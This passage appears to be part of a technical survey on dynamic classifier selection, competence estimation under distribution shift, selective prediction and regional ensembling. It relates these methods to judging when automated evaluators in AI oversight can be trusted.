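*Local class accuracy*, the other rule, also takes account of the classifier's answer on the new input. If classifier i assigns x to class ℓ, its score is

L_i(x) = (neighbours of class ℓ that c_i assigns to ℓ) / (all neighbours that c_i assigns to ℓ).

*META-DES.Oracle* (Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti, 2018) uses a version of this formula with probabilities in place of counts. In the imbalance study, Cruz and colleagues instead divide by the number of neighbours that truly belong to class ℓ. The difference matters for trust because the first version estimates how often the classifier is right when it answers ℓ, while the second gives a perfect score to a classifier that always answers ℓ.

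Ko and colleagues called their rules K-Nearest Oracles, or KNORA. *KNORA-Eliminate* selects every classifier that is right on all K neighbours, meaning A_i(x) = 1. If there is none, it drops the farthest neighbour and tries again. If no classifier is right even on the nearest neighbour, it uses the whole pool. *KNORA-Union* selects every classifier that is right on at least one neighbour and gives it one vote for each neighbour it gets right.

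*DES-P* compares each classifier with random guessing. In a problem with M classes, the score is

s_i(x) = A_i(x) − 1/M,

and the rule selects every classifier with a score above zero. If there is none, it also falls back on the whole pool.

The *randomized reference classifier* (DES-RRC) replaces the count of right answers with a probability. For each labelled example x_k, it models classifier i as a random classifier and computes the probability C_i(x_k) that this stand-in picks the right class. Two classifiers that are both right on an example can therefore earn different amounts of credit for it. The score adds up the credit over the whole calibration set, with less weight for distant examples:

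R_i(x) = Σ_k C_i(x_k) · exp(−d(x, x_k)²),

where d is the distance between the two inputs. An example at distance 0 has a weight of 1, one at distance 1 has 0.37, and one at distance 2 has 0.02. The rule selects the classifiers that score better than random guessing. For that comparison to make sense, the sum has to be divided by the total weight.

### Four classifiers and seven neighbours

*Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN* (Cruz, Zakane and colleagues, 2018) uses an example to show how the rules differ. A new input belongs to class A but lies close to the boundary with class B. Three of its seven nearest neighbours belong to A and four to B, so k-NN would wrongly classify the input as B. Four classifiers are available.

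| Classifier | Neighbours right | Answer on the new input | Overall local accuracy | Votes under KNORA-Union | DES-P score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 3 of 7 | A | 0.43 | 3 | −0.07 |
| c₂ | 6 of 7 | B | 0.86 | 6 | 0.36 |
| c₃ | 7 of 7 | A | 1.00 | 7 | 0.50 |
| c₄ | 4 of 7 | B | 0.57 | 4 | 0.07 |

Overall local accuracy selects c₃ and gives the right answer. So does KNORA-Eliminate, since only c₃ has a perfect record. KNORA-Union selects all four classifiers and ends in a tie, with ten votes for A from c₁ and c₃ and ten for B from c₂ and c₄. DES-P drops c₁, and the other three, with one vote each, choose B by two to one. If their votes were weighted by score, A would win by 0.50 to 0.43.

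To calculate local class accuracy, suppose also that c₁ answers A for every neighbour, c₄ answers B for every neighbour, and c₂'s one mistake is to assign an A neighbour to B. The first formula gives scores of 3/7 for c₁, 4/5 for c₂, 3/3 for c₃ and 4/7 for c₄, so the rule selects c₃. The second formula gives all four classifiers a score of 1, including c₁ and c₄, which each give a single answer for every neighbour.

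A perfect record on seven neighbours is weak evidence. By the bound used earlier for accepted verdicts, 7 out of 7 implies only that local accuracy is at least about 65%, at 95% confidence, because 0.65⁷ is about 0.05. At the same confidence, c₁'s 3 out of 7 is compatible with a local accuracy as high as 77%.

Even the 65% is too high for a classifier that a rule has picked because of its record. The same problem arose earlier with the luckiest of 20 evaluators. If 100 classifiers guessed independently in a two-class problem, there would be a 54% chance that at least one got all seven neighbours right, although real classifiers from the same pool are not independent because they make related mistakes.

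A larger neighbourhood would give stronger evidence, but about accuracy over a wider region. The smallest dataset in the comparison below has 178 examples, half of them in the calibration set. The 59 neighbours needed to support 95% accuracy would be two-thirds of that set.

Selection can still work with so little evidence, because it only has to pick better classifiers more often than worse ones. Choosing c₃ over c₄ is sensible if c₃ is probably better, but acting on c₃'s verdict requires c₃ to be accurate enough for the purpose, and seven neighbours are too few to establish that.

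### Training a classifier to do the selecting

Each of these rules relies on one kind of evidence. *META-DES* (Cruz, Sabourin and colleagues, 2018; first published in a journal in 2015) combines several kinds by training a second classifier, the meta-classifier, to predict whether a given member of the pool will be right on a given input.

The method trains the pool of classifiers on half of the training data and uses the other half for the meta-classifier. It keeps only the examples in the second half on which agreement within the pool is below 70%, since these are the cases where selection can change the answer. For each remaining example and each classifier in the pool, it computes 21 numbers, called meta-features, and records whether the classifier was right. The meta-classifier, a neural network with ten hidden units, learns to predict from the meta-features whether the classifier was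 right.

| Meta-feature | What it measures | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' classification | Whether the classifier is right on each of the seven nearest neighbours | 7 |
| Posterior probability | The classifier's class probability for each of those neighbours | 7 |
| Overall local accuracy | The share of the seven neighbours that it gets right | 1 |
| Output-profile classification | Whether it is right on each of the five examples with the most similar output profiles | 5 |
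| Confidence | The distance from the new input to the classifier's decision boundary | 1 |

An output profile is the list of answers that all the classifiers in the pool give to one input. Two inputs can have similar profiles even if their measurements are far apart. When a new input arrives, the system computes the same 21 numbers for each classifier, and the classifiers that the network labels competent decide the answer by majority vote.

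With 200 examples and 100 classifiers, this procedure produces 20,000 training records for the meta-classifier. Cruz and colleagues see this as a way around a shortage of data. But the 100 records from each example share the same neighbours and right answer, so the 20,000 records contain much less information than 20,000 separate examples would.

The later version, META-DES.Oracle, uses 15 kinds of meta-feature, totaling 67 numbers. For each dataset, a search looks for the subset of these numbers that brings competence estimates closest to 1 for classifiers that are right and 0 for those that are wrong. The selected classifiers then vote with weights equal to their estimated competence. Without the search, Cruz and colleagues found that using all 15 kinds gave no significant improvement over an earlier version with five.

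An artificial problem with two intertwined classes shows what the method can do in good conditions. The pool had only five perceptrons, and the best was right on 53.5% of the test inputs. For 99.5% of the inputs, at least one of the five was right. META-DES reached 94.5% accuracy and META-DES.Oracle 97%, so they nearly always found a suitable classifier in a pool whose members were little better than guessing. But the labels contained no noise, and the calibration set had 500 examples with only two measurements each.

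### Eighteen techniques on thirty datasets

*Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN*, a 2017 conference paper, is the largest comparison here. It examines whether k-NN alone would be enough, since neighbours matter so much to dynamic selection. It compares k-NN with 18 dynamic selection techniques on 30 datasets of 178 to 48,842 examples, mostly from public collections of medical, financial and technical data. Each experiment ran 20 times with new random splits. A quarter of the data trained a pool of 100 perceptrons, half served as the calibration set, and a quarter was for testing. k-NN received both the training and calibration data, so it had the same labelled examples as the dynamic selection techniques.

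| Method | Mean accuracy over 30 datasets | Mean rank among 20 methods |
|---|---|---|
| META-DES.Oracle | 83.9% | 4.1 |
| META-DES | 83.2% | 4.4 |
| DES-P | 82.3% | 7.6 |
| DES-RRC | 82.1% | 6.4 |
| KNORA-Union | 81.7% | 7.3 |
| KNORA-Eliminate | 80.4% | 10.4 |
| Overall local accuracy | 79.9% | 11.1 |
| Local class accuracy | 79.6% | 10.8 |
| 7-nearest-neighbour | 77.4% | 13.0 |

Seventeen of the 18 techniques had a higher mean accuracy than 7-nearest-neighbour, and 16 beat it on more datasets than chance would explain at the 5% level. The rules that select several classifiers mostly did better than those that select one, and the two learned selectors did best.

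To explain the gain, Cruz and colleagues sorted the test inputs by hardness, which they defined as the share of an input's seven nearest neighbours that belong to a different class. k-NN was the most accurate method on inputs with hardness below 0.4. At a hardness of about 0.7, its accuracy fell to around 5%, while the best dynamic techniques were right more than half the time. The whole advantage of dynamic selection came from hard inputs, which tend to lie near class boundaries.

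The definition of hardness almost guarantees this result. In a two-class problem, 7-nearest-neighbour misclassifies any input with five neighbours from the wrong class, if the hardness measure uses the same neighbours. Dynamic selection's accuracy on these inputs is more informative. It shows that grading classifiers on misleading neighbours can still lead to the right answer, provided some classifier in the pool separates the classes there. But 20 of the 30 datasets have only two classes, where an accuracy slightly above 50% is close to guessing. Someone who had to act on these verdicts would do better to withhold them.

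Cruz and colleagues suggest a system that uses k-NN for easy inputs and dynamic selection for hard ones. However, hardness depends on the new input's correct class, which is unknown. The system could instead use the split among the neighbours, counting four against three as hard. But an input whose seven neighbours all belong to the wrong class would then be rated as easy.

### Plain votes, strong single models and the Oracle

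A dynamic method should at least beat static methods that use the same pool, because beating k-NN does not show that selection is worthwhile. The META-DES paper attributes this requirement to a review by Britto, Sabourin and Oliveira (2014), *Dynamic selection of classifiers*. On the same 30 datasets, a majority vote of 100 perceptrons classified 79.5% of inputs correctly on average, and the single perceptron that did best in validation classified 79.1% correctly. META-DES averaged 82.9%. The simple selection rules hardly improved on the vote, with 79.9% for overall local accuracy, 80.4% for KNORA-Eliminate and 80.7% for KNORA-Union.

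About a fifth of META-DES's 3.3-point gain over the vote came from two artificial datasets, Banana and Lithuanian, where the classes curve around each other. A vote of straight-line classifiers fits these shapes badly, and it scored 81% and 82%. META-DES scored 92% and 93% by using different lines in different places. On these datasets, dynamic selection mostly makes up for the pool's being limited to straight lines. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that can fit curved boundaries, scored 98% and 96%.

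Cruz and colleagues note that the literature lacked comparisons with strong single models. In their tests, META-DES.Oracle averaged 84.0% over the 30 datasets, versus 83.3% for the support vector machine and 81.8% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.36 and p = 0.20), so a well-chosen pool of weak classifiers can match a strong classifier. These experiments provide no evidence that selecting among strong classifiers would bring a similar gain, and earlier studies cited in the META-DES paper got better results from pools of weak classifiers.

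Researchers measure the room for improvement with the Oracle, a hypothetical selector that picks a correct classifier whenever the pool contains one. In the META-DES experiments, the Oracle's average accuracy was 96.4%. META-DES closed about a fifth of the gap between the plain vote and the Oracle, leaving 13.5 percentage points.

Not all of that gap is attainable. The Oracle fails only when every classifier in the pool is wrong, so ten classifiers guessing independently on a two-class problem would give it an accuracy of 99.9%, even though no selector could tell which of them were right. On a set of liver-patient records (ILPD), the vote was right 67.2% of the time, META-DES 69.4% and the Oracle 99.1%. A better selector might close part of the 30-point difference between META-DES and the Oracle, but part of it certainly comes from some of the 100 classifiers being right by chance. The Oracle's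 accuracy does not show how large each part is.

On a dataset of faults in steel plates, the Oracle failed on 11% of the inputs because no classifier in the pool was right. Every selection rule gives a wrong answer on those inputs.

### When the neighbours mislead

#### Noise

A mislabelled or atypical example can do more harm than one bad vote. Suppose an input lies well inside class A, but one of its seven neighbours is labelled B. KNORA-Eliminate selects classifiers that are right on all seven. If a classifier meets this condition, it has probably fitted the noise, yet the rule selects it over the sensible classifiers.

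Cruz, Cavalcanti and Ren (2018) tested KNORA-Eliminate with pools of ten perceptrons on nine datasets in *A Method For Dynamic Ensemble Selection Based on a Filter*, a paper from a 2011 conference. It was less accurate than a plain vote of the same classifiers on five datasets, including image segmentation, where it scored 59.1% against 65.3%, but it beat the vote by 7.4 points on Banana. They concluded that the quality of the region of competence limits dynamic selection, because KNORA-Eliminate's accuracy was close to that of k-NN on most of the datasets. However, KNORA-Eliminate was nine points more accurate than k-NN on vehicle silhouettes and 27 points less accurate on image segmentation.

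Their remedy has two parts. A filter first removes every calibration example that its own nearest neighbours would misclassify. An adaptive distance then makes examples near a class boundary seem farther away:

D(x, x_k) = d(x, x_k) / r_k,

where r_k is the distance from x_k to the nearest example of another class. An example at distance 2 with r_k = 4 has an adaptive distance of 0.5, and one at distance 1 with r_k = 0.5 has an adaptive distance of 2, so the first now counts as the nearer neighbour.

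With both changes, the method was significantly more accurate than KNORA-Eliminate on five of the nine datasets. The results also depended on how many neighbours the filter used. On image segmentation, accuracy rose to 88.7% with one neighbour but only to 63.9% with three. Cruz and colleagues later compared 11 methods on 30 datasets for META-DES.Oracle, and the filtered method had a worse average rank (5.9) than KNORA-Eliminate (5.6).

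Filtering can also inflate estimates of competence. A calibration example whose label differs from its neighbours' labels may be mislabelled, or it may be a correctly labelled hard case. If the filter removes the hard cases, the classifiers will seem more competent than they are, mostly near boundaries, where caution matters most.

Other methods define regions without a list of neighbours. Some group the examples into clusters in advance. Others use fuzzy hyperboxes, which are boxes in measurement space whose influence fades beyond their edges. Two corners define a box, so the system doesn't have to search every example for each new input. Both approaches still assume that a classifier performs similarly on inputs that are close together.

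#### Class imbalance

If one class is much more common than the others, most neighbourhoods consist almost entirely of that class, and a classifier that always predicts it scores very well in them. The same problem arises with automated evaluators. Suppose 95% of the work in a calibration set is acceptable and the flawed work is scattered at random. A judge that passes everything is then right on all seven neighbours for 70% of inputs.

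FIRE-DES addresses this problem by removing some classifiers before the selection rule runs. If a neighbourhood contains more than one class, it keeps only classifiers that correctly label at least one pair of neighbours from different classes. In the example with four classifiers, c₁ and c₄ each give every neighbour the same label, so FIRE-DES would remove both. KNORA-Union would then choose the right class by seven votes to six instead of tying. Oliveira, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2018), in *K-Nearest Oracles Borderline Dynamic Classifier Ensemble Selection*, developed a version of KNORA-Eliminate for inputs near a boundary. Neither method can help when all seven neighbours belong to the common class.

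The other remedy is to change the calibration set. Cruz and colleagues tested 14 dynamic schemes and five ways of balancing the data on 26 datasets with three or more classes. In some datasets, the largest class was hundreds of times the size of the smallest. Dynamic selection outperformed static ensembles on two measures suited to imbalanced data, and balancing the data played an important part. One balancing technique, SMOTE, creates artificial examples of a rare class by picking points on the line between two real ones. This is reasonable for measurements such as blood pressure, but the point halfway between two flawed proofs doesn't correspond to any proof, so nobody can check whether the label "flawed" fits it.

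#### Many dimensions

Nearness also becomes less meaningful as the number of measurements grows. If examples are spread evenly over a square, a smaller square that holds 1% of them has sides a tenth as long. In 60 dimensions, a cube that holds 1% of the examples needs sides 93% as long as the whole range, so the nearest examples can differ from the new input in almost every respect. The problem is milder in real data, which are rarely spread so evenly. But the 30 datasets have at most 60 measurements each, and 28 of them have 30 or fewer, whereas language models' numerical representations of text often have thousands of dimensions.

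Comparing output profiles does not require distances between measurements. *Multiple Classifier Behaviour* (2001) removes neighbours whose profiles differ too much from that of the new input. *K-Nearest Output Profiles* searches for similar profiles from the start. META-DES.Oracle's search kept the profile meta-features on all 30 datasets, which suggests that they add information to the usual measures of local accuracy. Cruz and colleagues consider it a drawback that profiles describe the pool as a whole and neglect what each classifier does well locally. A small pool also limits the number of possible profiles. Five judges that each answer "pass" or "fail" can produce only 32, far fewer than a hundred classifiers can.

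#### Dependence on the calibration set

All of these methods assume that the calibration examples resemble the new inputs. In the 30-dataset experiments, the researchers ensured this by splitting each dataset at random and keeping the class proportions equal across the splits. Their results therefore don't measure performance after the inputs change, which separate experiments on dynamic combination under shift have examined. Cruz and colleagues warn in the META-DES paper that any difference between the calibration and test data may reduce accuracy.

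### From choosing a classifier to trusting a verdict

For oversight, the pool would consist of several judges or reward models, and the calibration set would be work that experts had already graded. Recording how the evaluators perform on that work is easy, but finding a measure of similarity that tracks whether an evaluator will be right is harder. Two proofs of the same theorem may have nearly identical wording but differ in one step that makes one of them invalid. A judge that passes both is right about the valid proof and wrong about the invalid one, yet a measure based on topic or wording would rate the two proofs as similar.

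Even with good neighbours, most of the rules only compare classifiers with each other. Overall local accuracy selects the classifier that is right on the most neighbours, even if that is only two out of seven. DES-P sets an absolute standard, but a low one. In a two-class problem, a classifier qualifies if it is right on four neighbours out of seven. Routing an input to the most suitable of several reward models has the same limitation as comparing classifiers, since the most suitable model may still be poor.

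Most of the methods also never abstain. KNORA-Eliminate and DES-P fall back on a vote of the whole pool when no classifier meets their standard, and Multiple Classifier Behaviour does so when no classifier is clearly ahead of the rest. This is reasonable for methods built to give every input a class. In oversight, the same situations are good occasions to escalate, because the system has found no sign of competence near the input. The number of neighbours that KNORA-Eliminate had to drop could also serve as a warning.

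Most of the rules also ignore another warning sign, the distance between an input and its neighbours. Every input has seven nearest neighbours, even one that lies far from all the labelled examples. The score of the randomized reference classifier does take distance into account. At a distance of 3 from every example, each weight is about 0.0001, so the undivided sum is close to zero for every classifier. Dividing by the total weight makes the score comparable with guessing, but hides that there was almost no evidence.

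The learned selectors are the closest to what is needed for oversight. META-DES.Oracle gives each classifier an estimated competence between 0 and 1, and its search favors estimates close to the actual outcomes. A user could replace its threshold of 0.5 with a stricter ε and abstain when no evaluator's estimated competence reaches it. The user would first have to check the estimates against fresh labels, because Cruz and colleagues report the accuracy of the final answers but not the calibration of the estimates.

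The original META-DES would need a further change. Its training leaves out examples on which the pool largely agrees, including errors that nearly every classifier makes. The omission matters little for choosing among classifiers, but an overseer most needs a warning when every available judge accepts the same flawed proof.

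## Experiments that move the test data away from the calibration data

In the dynamic selection benchmarks, random splits kept the test data similar to the calibration data. Other researchers make the two differ on purpose, for example by training on photographs and testing on cartoons, or by training on one year's records and testing on the next. They also know the right answers for the new data, so they can measure how much accuracy a competence estimator recovers and how many inputs it rejects to do so.

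### Image classifiers in an unseen domain

*Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (Müller, Radev and colleagues, 2023) uses six image collections, each divided into several domains. PACS, for example, contains photographs, art images, cartoons and sketches of the same classes of object. In each task, a classifier trains on every domain except one and then labels images from the missing domain. The collections provide 32 such tasks, and combining them with nine classifiers and nine scores for estimating competence gave 2,592 experiments.

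A high "incompetence score" should mean that the classifier is likely to be wrong. Three of these scores illustrate the main approaches.

The *softmax* score uses only the classifier's output. A classifier produces a raw number z_c, called a logit, for each class c, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The incompetence score is the negative of the highest probability, so an image that gets 0.98 for "dog" has a lower score than one that gets 0.55.

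*Deep-KNN* scores an image by the distance from the network's internal representation of it to the nearest representation of a training image, ignoring the network's output. Dynamic selection also looks for neighbours, but it checks whether the classifier was right on them, which Deep-KNN does not do.

*ViM*, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the two kinds of evidence. The representations of the training images vary mostly along a limited number of directions. ViM measures how much of a new representation lies outside those directions, converts that amount to a logit for an imaginary extra class, and applies softmax to all the logits. The score is the probability of the imaginary class, which is high when the representation is unusual and no real class has a strong logit.

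Müller and colleagues set each threshold to accept 95% of validation images from the training domains, which requires no images from the new domain. They report coverage of the new images, *gain* and *gap*. Gain is the accuracy on accepted new images minus the accuracy on all new images. Gap is the accuracy on accepted new images minus the accuracy on familiar images. The table gives medians over domains and classifiers, with gain and gap in percentage points.

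| Collection | Deep-KNN: gain / gap / coverage | ViM: gain / gap / coverage | Softmax: gain / gap / coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 11 / 0 / 66% | 9 / 0 / 66% | 7 / −4 / 84% |
| OfficeHome | 8 / −13 / 82% | 5 / −14 / 87% | 8 / −12 / 84% |
| VLCS | 2 / −9 / 87% | 2 / −8 / 85% | 2 / −10 / 93% |
| TerraIncognita | 32 / −8 / 37% | 28 / −13 / 41% | 4 / −38 / 85% |
| DomainNet | 4 / −6 / 85% | 2 / −8 / 90% | 3 / −8 / 94% |
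| SVIRO | 4 / 0 / 28% | 4 / 0 / 19% | 4 / 0 / 60% |

The largest differences are on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife pictures from automatic cameras, where the new domain is a camera in a new place. Deep-KNN gained 32 points of accuracy at 37% coverage, which left it 8 points below the accuracy on familiar images. Softmax gained only 4 points at 85% coverage and was still 38 points below. The classifiers' confidence stayed high at the new location, so a confidence threshold set on familiar images rejected few of their mistakes.

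Part of Deep-KNN's lead comes from rejecting more images. Müller and colleagues also compared ViM with a logit-based score over the whole range of coverage on PACS and TerraIncognita, and found similar trade-offs. The distance-based scores had an advantage mainly because a threshold fixed on familiar images became stricter on unfamiliar ones, which is useful to anyone who has to set the threshold in advance.

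The same property was wasteful on SVIRO, a collection of artificial images of car rear seats in which the new domain is a different car model. All three scores raised accuracy by 4 points, matching the accuracy on the familiar data, but softmax accepted 60% of the images while Deep-KNN accepted 28% and ViM 19%. A user could not have predicted from the familiar data alone whether the new domain would resemble TerraIncognita or SVIRO.

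A failure on VLCS is worse for oversight. When LabelMe was the new domain, Deep-KNN accepted 98% of the images, although accuracy on them was 27 points lower than on the familiar domains. The images were close to the training data in the network's representation, but the network often misclassified them. Softmax did little better, accepting 94% of the images with a 26-point gap in accuracy. Müller and colleagues describe such cases as extremely rare in their experiments for the better scores, but a user without labels would have had no warning of this one.

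Three other scores were weak almost everywhere. They fit a statistical distribution to the representations or measure how well a few directions can reconstruct them. One of them, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class cluster, gained 1 point on PACS and 5 on TerraIncognita. The ALICE score measures familiarity in nearly the same way and also assumes that the evaluator has no competence on unfamiliar inputs.

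Distance was more useful when some images had no right answer among the available classes. For 16 of the tasks, Müller and colleagues mixed in images from unknown classes, up to a share of 25%, such as sketches of alarm clocks for a classifier with no such class. Accepting such an image is always an error. As the share of these images rose, ViM's gain increased the most, while the softmax and logit scores were worse at rejecting them. But ViM and Deep-KNN also rejected many images from known classes that the classifier had labelled correctly.

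### Learning the threshold and training for robustness

The 95th percentile is not tied to any target accuracy. Müller and colleagues therefore tried to learn a threshold that would be. Using familiar data, they estimated the probability of a wrong answer at each value of the score,

P(classifier is wrong | score = s),

with a model that can only rise as s rises. They then accepted an image if this probability was at most 1 minus the familiar accuracy. If the classifier is right on 90% of familiar images, for example, the rule accepts images with an estimated error probability of up to 10%.

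On familiar data, the accepted images should then be at least 90% accurate. In a new domain, this also requires a given score to carry the same risk of error as before, which is not guaranteed. With ViM, accuracy on the accepted images reached the level seen on familiar data in most cases, but coverage was low. A logit-based score accepted more images but often missed the target, notably on TerraIncognita. ViM also failed in some domains, and Müller and colleagues call the approach tentative.

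Six of the nine classifiers were trained with methods designed to withstand a change of domain. The other three had ordinary training and different architectures. At the 95th-percentile threshold, none of the six was consistently and significantly more accurate on accepted images than the simplest ordinary network. Their accuracy on all new images was no better either, so robustness training did not reduce the need for a competence estimator.

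### Ranking errors and recognising outliers

A threshold can fail because the score ranks inputs badly or because the threshold cuts a good ranking in the wrong place. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared scores by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which needs no threshold. AURC is the selective error rate averaged over all levels of coverage. For the ten invented verdicts in the table of confidences and outcomes, the rate is 0 when we accept the top one, two or three, 1/4 for the top four, and 3/10 for all ten. The average over the ten levels is 0.15. Confident mistakes dominate this measure, and the mistake on verdict 4 accounts for 72% of it.

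The benchmark covers six image collections and several kinds of shift, including new hospitals and camera sites, subtypes missing from the training data, blurred or noisy images, and entirely new classes. None of the published methods tested beat softmax probabilities across this range. On wildlife pictures from new cameras, a vision transformer had an average selective error rate of 7.1% with the softmax score and 17.0% with Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance was slightly better, at 4.9% against 5.3%, when a network trained on house numbers was tested on photographs of animals and vehicles.

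This result is compatible with Deep-KNN's success on TerraIncognita. Jaeger and colleagues did not test Deep-KNN or ViM, and the distance they did test also performed poorly in Müller and colleagues' experiments. Softmax probabilities can also rank images from a new camera well even when they are all too high. A user who could inspect the whole ranking would find them useful, but a threshold set on familiar images would let too many errors through.

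Jaeger and colleagues tested such a threshold on images from 100 classes, using a statistical bound on the error rate with a target of 15%. The error rate among accepted answers met the target on unshifted images, but exceeded it by a growing margin as the researchers corrupted the images more heavily.

They also found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many probabilities close to 1 to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For one transformer, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers fell from 0.95 to 0.86 as a result. A poor result for the softmax score may therefore be due to rounding.

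Their main objection is that researchers test outlier detectors on whether they flag unusual inputs, regardless of whether the classifier was wrong about them. If the purpose is to catch errors, the test should measure how well the detector flags inputs the classifier gets wrong. Under the usual tests, a detector scores well for rejecting a cartoon dog that the classifier labelled correctly, and also for accepting an ordinary photograph that the classifier got wrong.

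Later studies still use confidence as the baseline. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) re-ranks the methods on the same benchmark. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, 2024) considers new classes and changed images together, and reports that two margin-based scores were more reliable than existing ones. A margin measures how far the leading class is ahead of its rivals. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which adds a distance signal to confidence, notes that large comparisons repeatedly find simple confidence scores hard to beat once the classifiers are well trained.

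### Questions from another source

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, ran a similar experiment on text. Their model, a version of the language model BERT, reads a passage and selects the words that answer a question. They trained it on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each test mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other collections. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of the questions from the other collections.

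When the model's highest probability was 0.6, its answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% elsewhere. This is a real case of the problem illustrated earlier with simple questions and proofs.

Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether the first model's answer is right. The calibrator uses seven numbers: the five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. Half of its 3,200 training examples came from SQuAD and half from a third collection, always different from the one used in the test. For comparison, they trained a detector on the same features to predict only whether a question came from SQuAD.

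| Basis for accepting an answer | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the question is from SQuAD | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Highest answer probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a third collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of right and wrong answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

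These figures use the test labels to find the best threshold, so they show how well each method ranks answers. A user without labels from the new collection could not be sure of setting the threshold correctly.

The labelled examples from the third collection were more useful for training the calibrator than for training the question-answering model further, since the further training raised coverage at 80% accuracy only to 51.8%. They helped most when the third collection resembled the unknown one. Examples from TriviaQA helped with SearchQA and vice versa, as both collections use snippets from web pages, but no collection helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. The calibrator was hardly better than the highest probability when the test contained only SQuAD questions or only new ones, so its advantage came from comparing answers across the two groups.

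### Rejecting everything unfamiliar

Rajendran and LeVine would reject an unfamiliar input outright. Kamath and colleagues call this too conservative because the model answers many unfamiliar questions correctly, and the 37.9% coverage of their detector seems to confirm this.

That figure overstates the case, however. A perfect detector would accept all the SQuAD questions and nothing else, giving 50% coverage at 81% accuracy. That coverage is slightly better than the highest probability achieves and only six points below the best calibrator in the table. The actual detector did worse because it could not reliably recognise questions from a collection it had never seen. At the 90% target, outright rejection is also limited because the model is right on only 81% of SQuAD questions, and knowing that a question comes from SQuAD does not help to find the other 19%.

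The overall accuracy of the calibrator's accepted answers overstates their accuracy on unfamiliar questions. When the accepted answers were 80% accurate overall, about a third of them were answers to unfamiliar questions, and only 60% of those were right, compared with 89% on SQuAD. When overall accuracy was 90%, accuracy on unfamiliar questions was 72%. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the labels were imperfect. For one pair of collections, Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident answers that had been marked wrong and found that 62% were acceptable or nearly matched the wording of the reference answer.

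Whether to accept unfamiliar inputs therefore depends partly on whether the accuracy target applies to all inputs together or to unfamiliar ones separately. A search engine might reasonably use one target for everything. An overseer who uses an evaluator on a new kind of proof needs a separate target for those proofs, so that accuracy on familiar questions doesn't offset errors on them. The decision also depends on how the inputs are unfamiliar. Rejecting an image of an unknown class is right because no available answer can be correct, but rejecting images that differ only in drawing style discards many good answers. A distance or confidence score is not enough to make this decision without some labels from the new work.

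### What a few hundred new labels can buy

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, studied what to do with such labels when several models are available. The models predict numbers, such as house prices or the demand for rental bicycles. One option is a static blend, which keeps each model's weight fixed across all inputs. The other is to divide the inputs into regions and use different weights in each.

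Disagreement between two models isn't enough to show whether regional weights will help. Suppose model A is right in the north and 4 units too high in the south, while model B is the reverse. With equal numbers of inputs in the two regions, the best static blend gives each model half the weight and is 2 units too high everywhere, for a squared error of 4. Regional weights reduce the error to zero. Now suppose A is right everywhere and B is always 4 units too high. The models disagree just as much as before, but a static blend that gives B no weight already has zero error, so regional weights can't improve on it.

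To find out, Zhou and Lin use a probe, a random sample of 512 labelled examples from the new distribution. They first divide the inputs into eight regions by similarity, without looking at the labels. They then set aside 205 of the labelled examples for a diagnostic and split them into five parts. They fit both kinds of weights on four parts, measure the squared errors on the fifth, and repeat until every part has had its turn. The whole procedure runs three times with different splits. The diagnostic is the average of

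(y − static prediction)² − (y − regional prediction)²,

where y is the right answer. A positive value favours regional weights. Testing on examples that did not help to fit the weights, known as cross-fitting, is essential because regional weights always fit their own training examples at least as well as static ones.

The researchers tested the diagnostic on 12 shifts, such as from incomes in California to incomes in Mississippi and West Virginia, or from white wine to red. Its rank correlation with the actual benefit of regional weights on separate test data was +0.98, where +1 means an identical ordering. The correlation was +0.36 for the same calculation without cross-fitting and +0.02 for disagreement between the models. The diagnostic was also right on the two shifts where it contradicted the researchers' recorded expectations.

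With only 12 shifts, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from +0.83 to +1.00. Adding four more shifts lowered the correlation to +0.83, with an interval from +0.46 to +1.00. The same team chose all the datasets, although it fixed the method before testing it on most of them.

An artificial experiment shows when regional weights are useful. Zhou and Lin added errors to the models' predictions and controlled whether the errors varied by region and whether one model in each region escaped them. The weights brought a clear benefit when both conditions held, but almost none when the errors only varied by region or when a single model escaped them everywhere. The benefit was close to zero with 64 labels, modest with 128 and substantial with 256. Regional weights therefore need considerably more labels than the 59 clean verdicts needed to support 95% accuracy for one evaluator,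 since the labels also have to determine weights for five models in eight regions.

### A gate before deployment

The diagnostic predicts whether regional weights will help on average but does not protect against a disastrous result. For that purpose, Zhou and Lin built a separate validation gate. They use 215 labelled examples to fit a static blend and six alternatives, and the remaining 92 to compare them. For the alternative with the largest average improvement over the static blend, they calculate

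lower bound = d̄ − 2.42 · s / √92,

where d̄ is the average improvement and s its standard deviation across the examples. They deploy the alternative only if the bound is above zero. The factor 2.42 allows for having picked the best of six. In effect, the average improvement has to exceed a quarter of its standard deviation, so the gate will miss many small but real benefits.

On four new datasets with three runs each, the gate kept the static blend ten times and deployed an alternative twice. Both deployments were on the Seoul bicycle rental data, where they reduced the test error by 11% and 16%. Of the 72 alternatives, 40 would have increased the test error if deployed without the gate. The gate rejected one for news article popularity that would have had 30.18 times the error of the static blend.

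These results support the gate more than they support regional trust. Both successful deployments used weights that vary smoothly with the input, and the gate never chose the regional method. In an earlier evaluation on the first 12 shifts, the gate chose the regional method once in 36 runs and deployed a single correction for all inputs 11 times. A single correction can fix a shared error, such as every model predicting too high. When labels are scarce, it is therefore sensible to try one before dividing the inputs into regions.

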